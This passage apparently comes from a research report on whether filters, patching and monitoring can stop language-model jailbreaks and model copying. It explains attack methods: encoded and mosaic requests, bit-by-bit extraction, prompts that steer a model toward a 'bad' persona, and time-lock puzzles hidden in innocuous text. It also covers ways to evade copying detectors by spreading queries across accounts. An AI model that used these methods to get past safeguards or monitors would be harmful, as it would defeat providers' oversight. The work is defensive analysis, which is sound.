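The search program also poses a problem, because it has to go through all the forbidden prompts up to a given length. Such a program would already contain a perfect, though extremely slow, filter, since it could check any prompt by listing all the forbidden prompts of that length and looking for a match. Searching all prompts, not just forbidden ones, would avoid this problem, but then the forbidden set would play no part in the search.

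The version for finite context windows has a more basic problem. If there are only finitely many forbidden prompts, a complete list of them would be a perfect filter. Such a list is logically possible, though far too long to write down. A proof that real filters must fail would have to show that every accurate filter is too large or too slow to use.

Vassilev also gives practical reasons, which don't depend on the theorem, to doubt that real guardrails stop everything. Attackers can hide a request in a poem, a role-play or a picture made of keyboard characters, or lead up to it gradually over a conversation. Vassilev adds that the request "Show me how people break encryption systems used by banks" could come from a historian, a student or a thief. A better filter wouldn't solve this, because the text is the same whoever sends it. These are good reasons to expect filters to miss some attacks,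 but measuring how many requires experiments.

### What a guarantee costs

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov et al., 2023) describes a filter that could come with a guarantee. The provider approves a list of templates in advance, such as "Help me draft an email to [Recipient] regarding [Subject]", and the system accepts or returns only text that matches one. People can check every template because the list is short.

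If the model also gives a fixed answer to each template, the provider can replace it with a table of stored answers. No prompt can then exploit the model, because it is no longer running. But customers lose the main reason to use a language model, which is that they can ask for things the provider didn't foresee.

Computer scientists have proved that a trade-off of this kind is unavoidable when the text is a program and the rules concern what the program does. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that implies no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour is permitted. They acknowledge that the theorem assumes unlimited memory and so doesn't strictly apply to real computers, but cite virus detection as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

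Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that must decide from the code whether each may run. The gatekeeper must support every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The paper examines the errors such a gatekeeper has to make.

Suppose a program looks for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and takes a forbidden action if it finds one. Mathematicians believe that no such number exists, but nobody has proved this claim, which is called Goldbach's conjecture. A proof that the program is safe would also prove the conjecture. If the program ever takes the forbidden action, running it for long enough will reveal this, but a million uneventful steps don't prove that the next one will be safe.

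Pérez-Acle proves these results for three rules:

| Rule | Can a finite rulebook confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never take a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the published output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |
| Any of these, judged over a fixed number of steps | Yes | Yes |

In the last row, any checker that is always right must spend nearly the whole time limit on some programs. These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle's simulations with 2.2 million random programs indicate that the difficulty comes from programs designed to cause it, not from typical ones.

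NIST claims that some harmful prompt always gets through. Pérez-Acle's theorem about forbidden actions shows almost the reverse. A gatekeeper can block every unsafe program by running only certified ones, but any gatekeeper that blocks them all must also refuse some safe programs.

### Answers in code and in pieces

Glukhov and colleagues also give two arguments that don't require unlimited memory. In one, a user asks the model to encode its answer, for example by shifting every letter three places along the alphabet. The encoded answer is as harmful as the original to anyone who can decode it, so the researchers require a filter to block both.

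Suppose the user and the model share a code that matches each forbidden answer with a permitted one, and the model sends the permitted answer whenever it would give the forbidden one. A filter that sees only the output can't distinguish an ordinary answer from an encoded one. Since any permitted text could stand for a forbidden one under some code, the filter has to block everything or allow everything.

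The proof assumes that the model can write its answer in whatever code the user chooses, and that the filter doesn't know the code. Glukhov and colleagues note that the models of 2023 made mistakes with such instructions, but that letting a model run programs could fix this. The proof also covers only filters that judge the output without reading the prompt. A filter that reads both might see the user explaining the code, and could then decode the answer or refuse the request.

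The other argument concerns an attack that needs no code, which the researchers call a mosaic prompt. The attacker asks for harmless parts in separate conversations and combines them afterwards. Their example is a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types. The attacker asks for an email inviting the reader to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that sends a file to a server. Each part has ordinary uses, and a filter that checks one text at a time cannot detect the combination.

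In the extreme case, a model is allowed to answer only "yes" or "no". A user who wants a forbidden text can ask whether its first bit is a 1, then its second, and so on. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions. This works only if the model can keep track of the hidden text and the filter allows such strange questions.

Mosaic attacks also require the attacker to know how the parts fit together. Someone who asks for the letters of the alphabet one at a time learns nothing, because they must already know the text to put the letters in order. The attack is therefore most useful to people who understand the task but want help with individual steps. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that providers should treat filtering as a security problem and combine it with access controls and monitoring.

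### Bringing out rare behaviour

Providers also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, study how much protection this gives without an external filter. They treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

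$P_-$ is the badly behaved source, $P_+$ the well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ the share of the bad source before anyone has entered a prompt. Safety training makes $\alpha$ very small. But a prompt $s$ changes the balance, because the model continues in the style of the source that was more likely to have produced the text so far:

$$\frac{\text{share of } P_- \text{ after } s}{\text{share of } P_+ \text{ after } s} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha} \cdot \frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}$$

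An attacker can therefore write a prompt that sounds like the bad source. On average, each such sentence raises the logarithm of this ratio by at least some amount $\beta$, which measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt that makes the model behave almost as badly as $P_-$, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

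Here $\epsilon$ is the remaining difference in behaviour, on a scale from −1 to 1. Their experiments with Meta's LLaMA models suggested values of 18 to 30 for $\ln(1/\alpha)$ and 5 to 20 for $\beta$. If $\ln(1/\alpha)$ is 20, $\beta$ is 10 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the formula gives about 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Further safety training that made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller would add only 0.7 of a sentence, as would generating 1,000 answers and choosing the best-behaved one.

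The researchers tested this on a version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters that Meta had trained to behave well in chats. They trained another copy to make disagreeable statements, then used its sentences as prompts for the original. After a few sentences, the original began to answer the same way. A standard instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

The proof assumes that the model is a mixture of a good source and a bad one, that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt, and that the two remain distinguishable as the prompt gets longer. Wolf and colleagues couldn't isolate the two sources inside a real model, so they used the disagreeable copy as a stand-in for the bad one. They also tested expressions of attitude, such as hostility to immigration, rather than dangerous technical knowledge, which a model may lack even if it can adopt an unpleasant tone.

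The result also doesn't show that such a prompt would get past a filter. The prompts in the experiment were sentences that openly displayed the unwanted behaviour, so a separate classifier might easily recognise them. Limiting prompt length could also help in theory, because a better-behaved model takes a longer prompt to corrupt. But Wolf and colleagues show that an attacker can spread the text over several turns of a conversation, although this takes more text in total.

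### Requests that a fast filter can't read

A filter has to use little compute because it checks every prompt. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this limit can be a weakness. Their proof assumes that the filter accepts harmless prompts with high probability, which rules out a filter that blocks everything.

Their attack uses a time-lock puzzle, a calculation that takes a long time unless you know a shortcut. The solver has to square a number again and again, keeping only the remainder after dividing by some number $N$:

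$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod N, \qquad N = p \cdot q$$

Suppose $N$ is 77, $r$ is 2 and $t$ is 10. Someone who doesn't know the factors of 77 has to start with 2 and square ten times in a row, modulo 77, to get 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 times 11 can instead divide the exponent, $2^{10}$ or 1,024, by $6 \times 10 = 60$, keep the remainder, 4, and compute $2^4 = 16$ directly. With a much larger $N$, nobody can easily find the factors. If $t$ is a billion, the solver has to do a billion squarings one after another, while the person who made the puzzle knows the factors and can still use the shortcut.

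The attacker uses the puzzle's answer as a key to encrypt a forbidden request. The puzzle and the encrypted request together look like random bits. The attacker then has a small model write a harmless-looking prompt, using these bits instead of random draws to choose the words. The text reads like any other prompt from the small model, but the bits can be recovered from the words.

The target model recovers the bits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter that runs much faster than the target doesn't have time to solve the puzzle and, if the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, can't detect that the prompt contains one.

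The theorem shows that such a target model exists, but it doesn't show that any commercial model works this way. Ball and colleagues built theirs to look for hidden puzzles and acknowledge that its behaviour is contrived. An attacker could try to explain the decoding steps to an ordinary model, but the filter could read that explanation too. The researchers reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, thieves stole over $60 million through a supposedly theoretical flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

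Ball and colleagues' main theorem doesn't rule out a filter that has as much computing time as the model, or one that can examine the model's internal calculations. Such a filter could cost as much to run as the model. They ask why anyone who had such a capable and trustworthy filter would still use the untrusted model. One possible answer is that judging a request may need different training from fulfilling it, even if both take the same computing power.

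They extend the result to stronger filters by giving the model a secret key for reading hidden requests. This assumes the model cooperates with the attacker, which is realistic if someone has tampered with it but not in an ordinary jailbreak. They also prove that some harmful outputs can be indistinguishable from safe ones, even to a filter with more computing time than the model. But they define harm to suit the hidden message, so the proof doesn't show that recognising instructions for a weapon is equally hard.

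### Copying with permitted prompts

All of these attackers want something the provider forbids, while a copier usually doesn't. Jiang's training prompts, for example, were the kinds of requests customers are supposed to make, so even a perfect filter against harmful content wouldn't stop a copier from collecting the answers.

The provider could also try to forbid copying, but if an honest customer and a copier ask the same question, a filter given only the text has to block both or neither. The two differ in who they are, what else they have asked and what they do with the answer. None of this is in the prompt, so a better classifier for single prompts can't tell them apart.

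Distillation resembles a mosaic attack, because each answer is harmless by itself and the copier combines them later. But a filter would block a keylogger assembled this way if the whole text passed through it, whereas distillation produces the weights of a new model, which never pass through the provider's filter.

Content filters can keep particular abilities out of a copy. If a model refuses to help with hacking, a copy trained on its refusals doesn't learn how to hack from them. Zhipu's failed attempt to copy Fable's hacking skills is an example, if Anthropic's account is correct. A copier who wants a forbidden ability has to get past the filters, usually thousands of times. If 1% of attempts succeed, collecting 10,000 forbidden answers takes about a million attempts, unless the copier finds one trick that works for nearly all of them. A proof that at least one successful prompt exists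 is therefore weak evidence that such copying is practical.

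## Can filters be patched faster than attackers adapt?

Once a provider has seen an example of an attack, it can often retrain a filter to stop most variants. Skilled attackers then look for a different attack, although the best filters now delay them for hours instead of minutes. Whether the provider stays ahead depends largely on how soon it notices each new attack. Most of the evidence concerns harmful requests, and only some of it applies to model copying.

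### The case against patching

Sander Schulhoff runs HackAPrompt, a platform where people compete to attack language models. In *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, he says that developers who patch a bug in ordinary code can be 99.99% sure they have fixed it, while those who try to patch a model can be 99.99% sure they haven't. His example is Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI assistant. Comet's developer, Perplexity, said it had patched a reported weakness, but the weakness was still there. The same thing happened after a second report.

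Schulhoff is writing about jailbreaks and prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to do something its developer has forbidden. In prompt injection, an attacker typically plants instructions in text the model will read, such as an email. Schulhoff explicitly leaves out the theft of weights. His two percentages are rhetorical and were not measured. He also sells courses and testing services to companies that worry about these attacks.

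In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why such weaknesses persist. Suppose a recruiter's software uses a model to score job applications, and one applicant hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it. The patch for SQL injection works because a database can keep commands and data apart. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, so nothing inside it marks the CV as data. David C concludes that developers may never be able to stop prompt injection completely. He also warns against filtering for known bad phrases, because attackers can always reword them.

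He recommends limiting what the model can do. When it reads an email from a stranger, for example, it should have no more privileges than the stranger. That limit is ordinary code, which an engineer can inspect. It doesn't help much against jailbreaks, because the user is allowed to give instructions and the answer itself is the harm.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), a Microsoft paper, describes testing whole products with realistic attacks instead of relying on safety benchmarks for the model alone. A product includes a lot of ordinary code that engineers can patch, as OpenAI did when it closed the log-probability leak. The argument that patching fails applies to the trained parts, which include most filters.

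### What retraining changes

In its simplest form, a trained filter describes each prompt $x$ with a list of numbers $\phi(x)$, called features. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and blocks the prompt if this score is high enough. When a developer trains the filter on an attack $x_0$ that got through, one training step changes the score of any other prompt $x$ by

$$\Delta s(x) = \eta\,(1-p)\;\phi(x_0)\cdot\phi(x)$$

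Here $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the probability the filter had assigned to $x_0$ being forbidden. The last part measures how many features the two prompts share.

Suppose a filter has three features, which record whether a prompt names a forbidden subject in English, whether it asks for a story and whether it is in Welsh. An attacker gets through by asking for a story about the forbidden subject, so $\phi(x_0)$ is (1, 1, 0). If $\eta$ is 2 and $p$ is 0.5, the update has these effects:

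| Prompt | Features | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Another story about the forbidden subject | (1, 1, 0) | +2 |
| A harmless bedtime story | (0, 1, 0) | +1 |
| The forbidden request in Welsh | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

The update makes the filter better at stopping similar stories, but the Welsh request is as likely to succeed as before. The filter also becomes more likely to block bedtime stories, so developers usually train it on harmless stories at the same time.

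Real filters have thousands of unnamed features that emerged in training, so a developer can't tell which attack variants an update blocks by inspecting the filter and has to test them. If 1,000 variants all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of such variants succeed. But this holds only for variants chosen in the same way as the test set, and attackers choose their own. Even at a success rate of 0.3%, an attacker with an automated tool would succeed about once every 330 attempts.

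Schulhoff is therefore right that developers can't verify that a retrained model or filter stops every variant. But an update that stops most of them is still useful, and experiments can estimate how many it stops.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Researchers usually test a defence on a fixed list of old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the papers that introduced these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded.

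| What the defence does | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Adds protective text to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Trains the model on example attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters prompts or answers | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| Relies on a test hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON in 76%, or 95% if attackers knew its design |

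Adaptive attacks sometimes succeeded far more often than attacks from a fixed list. Against MetaSecAlign, the fixed list succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. People were even more effective than automated attacks. In an online competition with more than 500 participants, human attackers beat every scenario. On a selected subset, automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

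Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether anyone could break each defence, regardless of cost. When attacking the filters, their software also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a commercial provider can keep secret. Three of the four filters were small models, and all four were tested only on prompt injection. The study therefore shows that the original evaluations were misleading, but not that every commercial filter is equally weak. Schulhoff co-wrote the study, so it isn't independent support for his view. Nasr and colleagues call filters limited but useful, because filters stop some unsophisticated attackers.

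Some filters fail even when attackers don't adapt to them. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) reports a test of LlamaGuard-8B, a widely used filter, on 100 openly harmful prompts and three disguised versions of each. The filter caught 72% of the open prompts, but only 50%, 20% and 12% of the three disguised sets.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The strongest published evidence for filters comes from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics, called a constitution. A language model writes thousands of example prompts and answers for each topic, and software rewrites them in other languages and in the style of known jailbreaks. One filter learns from these examples to judge prompts. Another judges each answer as the model writes it and can stop the answer partway through. To cover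 a new danger, the developer edits the list and generates new examples.

The first test used a prototype that guarded a Claude model. Anthropic offered outsiders up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more and submitted 113 reports. None of the reported methods got answers to all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unprotected model, though nine got answers to more than six at that level of detail.

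The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial service. Anthropic then built a more practical version, with a constitution covering chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 86% of 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak prompts succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. The filters required 23.7% more computing power and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

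People spent the 3,000 hours attacking the prototype. The fall from 86% to 4.4% comes from an automated test of the practical version, which people had not attacked, and the test used attacks that its designers had prepared in advance.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the filters with safety training of the model, using a sample of prompts from the first test. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and safety training reduced this only to 14%. A prompt filter cut the rate to 2%, and adding the answer filter cut it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is probably low because participants had reworded their questions to get past the filters, which made many of the answers less harmful.

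One report in the first test looked like a universal jailbreak but depended on a conventional bug. The software sent up to 128 more tokens after the filter signaled it to stop. Developers can fix that kind of bug in code, however unpredictable the filter is.

### The public challenge

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a Claude model protected by the new filters. The challenge had eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and held more than 300,000 conversations with the model.

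No participant answered all eight questions in the first five days. Four did so in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and another had come close. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

The challenge favoured attackers in two ways. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week to give participants a fixed target. In normal use, it could have investigated accounts that kept triggering the filters and updated the filters after a successful jailbreak. The challenge also told participants automatically whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out by trying the instructions. But a week is short compared with the time a commercial model stays on sale, and a state or criminal group could gain much more from a jailbreak than the $20,000 top prize.

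### The 2026 successor

Further testing at Anthropic revealed two weaknesses in the 2025 design. The prompt filter could miss a request that an attacker had split into pieces, and the answer filter checked the answer without the prompt. An answer that looks harmless on its own can have a different meaning when read with the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the two filters with one that reads the prompt and answer together, then reduced the computation it needed in two steps.

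| Version | Relative computing cost | Serious flaws found | Test queries | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads both | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| First check uses the model's own calculations | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

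A flaw counts as serious in the table if a single method got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The last version adds little compute because its first check reuses numbers the model already computes. Only about 5.5% of traffic goes to a second filter, which takes more compute. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and found one serious flaw, which took 30 hours to find, but no universal jailbreak.

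The saving in cost is clear, but the evidence that each version is safer than the last is weaker. The fourth version had one serious flaw in 198,000 queries. At the third version's rate, it would have had 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be luck. Together, the three newer versions had 8 serious flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the old design. Even that comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic changed the questions and payments between tests and used the filters to guard different models.

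A test also can't measure what attackers who didn't take part could do. Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the paid programme found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and substantial effort. Cunningham and colleagues all work at Anthropic, although the UK and US governments' testing institutes also attacked various versions.

Getting past a filter can lower the quality of the answers an attacker receives. Without a jailbreak, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly. Disguising the requests and answers lowered its accuracy to 49% with one method and 32.3% with another. Attackers can therefore reduce this loss by finding a better method.

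### How long a bypass takes

The AI Security Institute, a UK government body, measures how much work its experts need to get past commercial safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. For certain malicious requests, the experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one as the other. But they found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested, Computer Weekly reports.

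Xander Davies, who leads a red team at the institute, gives similar figures in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. Protection was uneven, with jailbreaks for biological misuse taking 5 hours and those for other harmful content taking 10 minutes. More capable models were hardly more resistant, since capability explained only about 10% of the differences between models. Davies attributes the gains to developers' engineering work on safeguards.

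More recent reports don't show that the time needed to jailbreak a model is still rising. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Hours of expert work could become a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because one expert's automated method can produce many attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The earlier figure was seven hours, but it was for a different model and possibly a different kind of request, so the two figures don't establish a trend.

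### Updating a filter from one example

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that developers accept that some attacks will succeed and focus on blocking them quickly. They tested this on six known jailbreak strategies and three language models, each behind a prompt filter. The filter's developer saw one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, with different harmful requests, and the developer retrained the filter on these imitations and on harmless prompts.

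After this update, attacks that used the same strategies succeeded less than 1/240 as often as before. Variants that the researchers had prepared and the developer hadn't seen succeeded less than 1/15 as often. If 600 out of 1,000 attacks of each kind had worked before the update, fewer than three of the familiar attacks and fewer than 40 of the variants would have worked after it. Across both kinds of attack, the success rate after the update was 12% without the imitations and about 1.3% with them.

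Peng and colleagues also tried having a language model write fixed text-matching rules. These worked well on familiar attacks but lost much more of their effect on the variants. Engineers can inspect such rules, which makes them easier to verify than retraining, but the rules stop only what they describe. Retraining can also stop related attacks that the developer never saw.

These results show that patching a trained filter can have some effect. But the researchers wrote the variants in advance, and nobody tried to defeat the updated filter. They say that attackers who knew how the updates worked might exploit them. Their method also assumes that the provider can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, and they warn that the method may not be enough where a single answer can do great damage.

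Several newer systems automate the updates. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes one that monitors a commercial filter's live traffic for two kinds of failure: new ways of disguising a request and new categories of harm. When the system confirms a failure, it produces an updated filter, and the paper follows six rounds of these updates. *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) describes a system that turns each failure into a written rule without changing the weights. The paper reports that protection improved as rules accumulated. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) searches for newly published research and collections of jailbreaks, which should help against attackers who copy known methods, but not against someone who keeps a new method private.

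A commercial case shows how narrow a patch can be. According to CybersecAsia, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 shortly after its release, and US export controls then led Anthropic to shut the model down temporarily. Anthropic brought it back with an updated filter that it said stopped the reported attack in over 99% of cases. That figure doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to find another jailbreak.

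### When a faster patch helps

A simple calculation shows how the time an attack takes to find and the speed of the response work together. Suppose an attacker needs $T$ hours to find a bypass, and the provider needs $D$ hours to notice and block it. If the attacker then starts again, the share of time during which the attacker has a working bypass is

$$\frac{D}{T+D}$$

| Time to find a bypass | Blocked after 3 days | Blocked after 2 hours |
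|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99.8% | 92% |
| 7 hours | 91% | 22% |
| 30 hours | 71% | 6% |

A provider needs both a filter that is hard to beat and a way of noticing when someone has beaten it. Raising the time an attacker needs from 10 minutes to 7 hours hardly matters if the provider takes three days to respond. Even a fast response achieves little if the filter can be beaten in 10 minutes. Retraining can make the filter harder to beat, but it does not help the provider detect successful attacks.

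Real attackers can do better than the formula suggests. They can find several bypasses and hold some back, or share one so that most people who use it spend no time searching. An attacker who rarely uses a bypass may also go unnoticed for months. But the formula also leaves out that an update covering related attacks can make the next bypass harder to find.

How much a delay discourages attackers depends on who they are. Schulhoff says that filters did not deter participants in his live challenges, but they had come to attack filters. A government or a large company can easily spare seven hours of expert work. That much work may stop someone acting alone who lacks the skill and patience, unless they can get a working method from someone else.

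### What carries over to copying

The success rates above apply only when a copier wants something the provider withholds, such as hacking skills or the hidden reasoning behind an answer, because collecting answers to ordinary questions never requires a bypass.

Even then, a leaky filter protects less against copying than against weapons. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the protection with an imaginary project in which the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. For a ten-step project, the chance of getting all ten is

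$$0.6^{10} \approx 0.6\%$$

An attacker copying a model who gets answers to 60% of 10,000 queries still has 6,000 training examples. The missing examples make the copy somewhat worse but don't ruin it the way one missing step can ruin a weapons project. If bypassing the filter also makes the model less accurate, the attacker has to discard the bad answers or train on them.

A copier who uses one bypass thousands of times also gives the provider thousands of examples of it, and Peng and colleagues needed only one example to retrain a filter. The harm builds up gradually, so the provider can still prevent much of it after the first answers have leaked, but only if it recognises the leak. It can compare an answer with the model's hidden reasoning to see whether that reasoning has leaked. A correct solution to a mathematics problem, however, contains nothing that identifies it as a leak.

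Every defence against copying needs to be tested against attackers who adapt to it. Antidistillation sampling, for example, looked much stronger before researchers tested it against a copier who adapted. OpenAI did test its newer protections for hidden reasoning against automated attackers that adapted, and their success rate was 0.2%. But people succeeded more often than automated search in some of the scenarios that Nasr and colleagues tested, so OpenAI's low rate may understate what skilled people could extract.

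## Can threat modelling and real-time monitoring take the place of patching?

Monitoring can catch model copying that no patch would stop, because a copier sends thousands of questions and each one gives the provider another chance to notice. But in an October 2026 benchmark, detectors missed nearly all the copying traffic when the copier reused ordinary people's questions. Threat modelling helps a provider decide what to patch, what to monitor and which losses to accept, but it doesn't stop any attack by itself.

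### A threat model for one provider

Imagine a company that sells access to a programming model and has a million customer accounts. To write a threat model, its security team first lists what it wants to protect and who might try to take it. It then estimates what each attacker could spend and how much the company could afford to lose, and chooses its defences last. The result might look like this:

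| | Rival company | State hackers | Lone criminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they want | The model's programming ability | The weight file | Help with one piece of malicious software |
| Budget | 16 million questions from 24,000 accounts | Up to $1 billion and several years | A few hundred prompts |
| Loss the company can tolerate | 100,000 answers | None | None |
| Main defences | Monitoring, identity checks, hidden reasoning | Isolated servers, a cap on outgoing data | Filters |

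The rival's budget matches the copying that Anthropic reported in February 2026, and the hackers' budget comes from the draft SL5 standard. The tolerable loss of 100,000 answers is a guess. Jiang trained a student model on 10,000, but nobody has established how many answers a rival needs for a competitive copy of a leading model. The team still has to write down a number, because without one it can't tell whether a defence is good enough.

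The team also has to state what the company itself can see and do. In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) do this for a honeypot, a defence that feeds copiers useless material. In their setup, the company can see the text, length and time of each query and the session or API key it came from, but not the copier's model or intentions. They also rule out blocking or slowing any request, to protect honest customers.

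With these numbers, the team can test a plan on paper. Suppose the company would ban each copying account after about 400 questions. A rival could then collect 100,000 answers with 250 accounts, and one proxy network was already running more than 20,000. So the company has to find copying accounts in groups, or make accounts harder to open. The team can also identify attacks that none of the chosen defences would affect. For example, a rival who buys transcripts from resellers never opens an account, and the company may have to accept that loss or go to court.

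### From one flag to a ban

Monitoring on this company's service might start when a customer asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Many honest customers write prompts like that, so a small classifier flags the prompt but lets the model answer. Software counts the flags on each account and, once an account has several, looks for similar accounts.

In its February report, Anthropic said that the accounts it linked to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of requests at coordinated times, which suggested that someone was spreading one job over many accounts. Another clue was that copying campaigns concentrated on a few subjects and repeated the same prompt structure. Moonshot's campaign was harder to recognise as a single operation because it used several types of account.

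An investigator then reads some of the requests and decides whether the group is copying the model. If so, the company bans all the accounts together, since banning them one by one would give the operator time to move the work elsewhere.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a similar sequence. The company's investigators start from automatic detection, tips from partners or public information. They review the activity, try to identify who is behind it and ban the accounts. They then use their findings to improve Anthropic's classifiers, policies and product safeguards, and share some of the findings with governments, partners and the public.

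Copiers can collect many responses while a provider reviews their activity. Alibaba's campaign made nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, so a two-hour delay then would have allowed about 250,000 more. A provider can reduce this loss by capping a suspicious account's usage during the review. A temporary cap also does less harm than a ban if the suspicion is wrong.

### Why volume helps the provider

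Suppose the classifier flags 1% of a copier's questions and 0.1% of an honest customer's. One flag is far too little evidence for a ban. But the February campaigns averaged 667 exchanges per account, and over that many questions a copier collects 6.67 flags on average, while an equally busy honest customer collects 0.667. If flags occur independently and $m$ is the average number per account, the probability of at least four is

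$$P(\text{at least 4 flags}) \approx 1 - e^{-m}\left(1 + m + \frac{m^2}{2} + \frac{m^3}{6}\right)$$

An alarm at four flags would therefore catch about 90% of copying accounts and 0.5% of honest ones, or some 4,900 per million. A different threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

| Flags needed for an alarm | Copying accounts caught | Honest accounts caught, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 96% | 30,000 |
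| 4 | 90% | 4,900 |
| 5 | 80% | 630 |
| 6 | 66% | 70 |

This works only because copying takes many questions, so a weak signal can be enough to catch a copier. If someone gets dangerous instructions on the first attempt, the same classifier has a 1% chance of flagging the request, and an alarm that requires four flags can't go off. To stop that person, the provider needs a much stronger filter, one that blocks most such requests immediately.

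The share of alarms that are correct depends on the number of honest customers. With 24,000 copying accounts and a million honest ones, an alarm set at four flags would go off for about 21,600 copiers and 4,900 honest customers, so nearly one alarm in five would be false. With 100 million honest accounts, about 96% of alarms would be false. These shares would be lower for a service where most customers ask far fewer than 667 questions, but a provider still can't simply ban every account that sets off an alarm.

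False alarms would also fall mainly on certain people. A teacher who asks for worked solutions all day may trigger the classifier repeatedly, so the assumption that flags are independent doesn't hold for such users.

A copier can defeat the alarm by asking more ordinary questions. If the classifier flags only 0.2% of the copier's questions, the alarm catches about 5% of copying accounts. If it flags 0.1%, the same rate as for honest customers, the alarm catches 0.5% of copying accounts and is no longer evidence of copying.

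A copier can also make detection less likely by spreading the questions across more accounts. With 100 questions per account, only 2% of copying accounts would reach four flags, although the copier would need 160,000 accounts to ask 16 million questions. The provider can respond by counting flags for groups of linked accounts, but it first has to work out which accounts are linked. A group of 20 such copying accounts would average 20 flags, compared with 2 for a group of 20 honest accounts. An alarm at 10 flags per group would catch 99.5% of copying groups and about one honest group in 20,000.

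### Detectors that compare whole batches

The flag rates above are invented, so the volume argument depends on whether a real detector can distinguish copying from ordinary use. Researchers have mostly looked for differences in batches of queries, because single queries reveal little.

PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) measures how far each query is from the most similar earlier one. These distances roughly follow a bell curve for ordinary users, while a copier's artificial queries tend to produce a different pattern. SEAT (Zhang et al., 2021) detects accounts that send too many similar pairs of queries. Both methods come from research on image classifiers, where a copier often sends many slightly altered versions of one picture.

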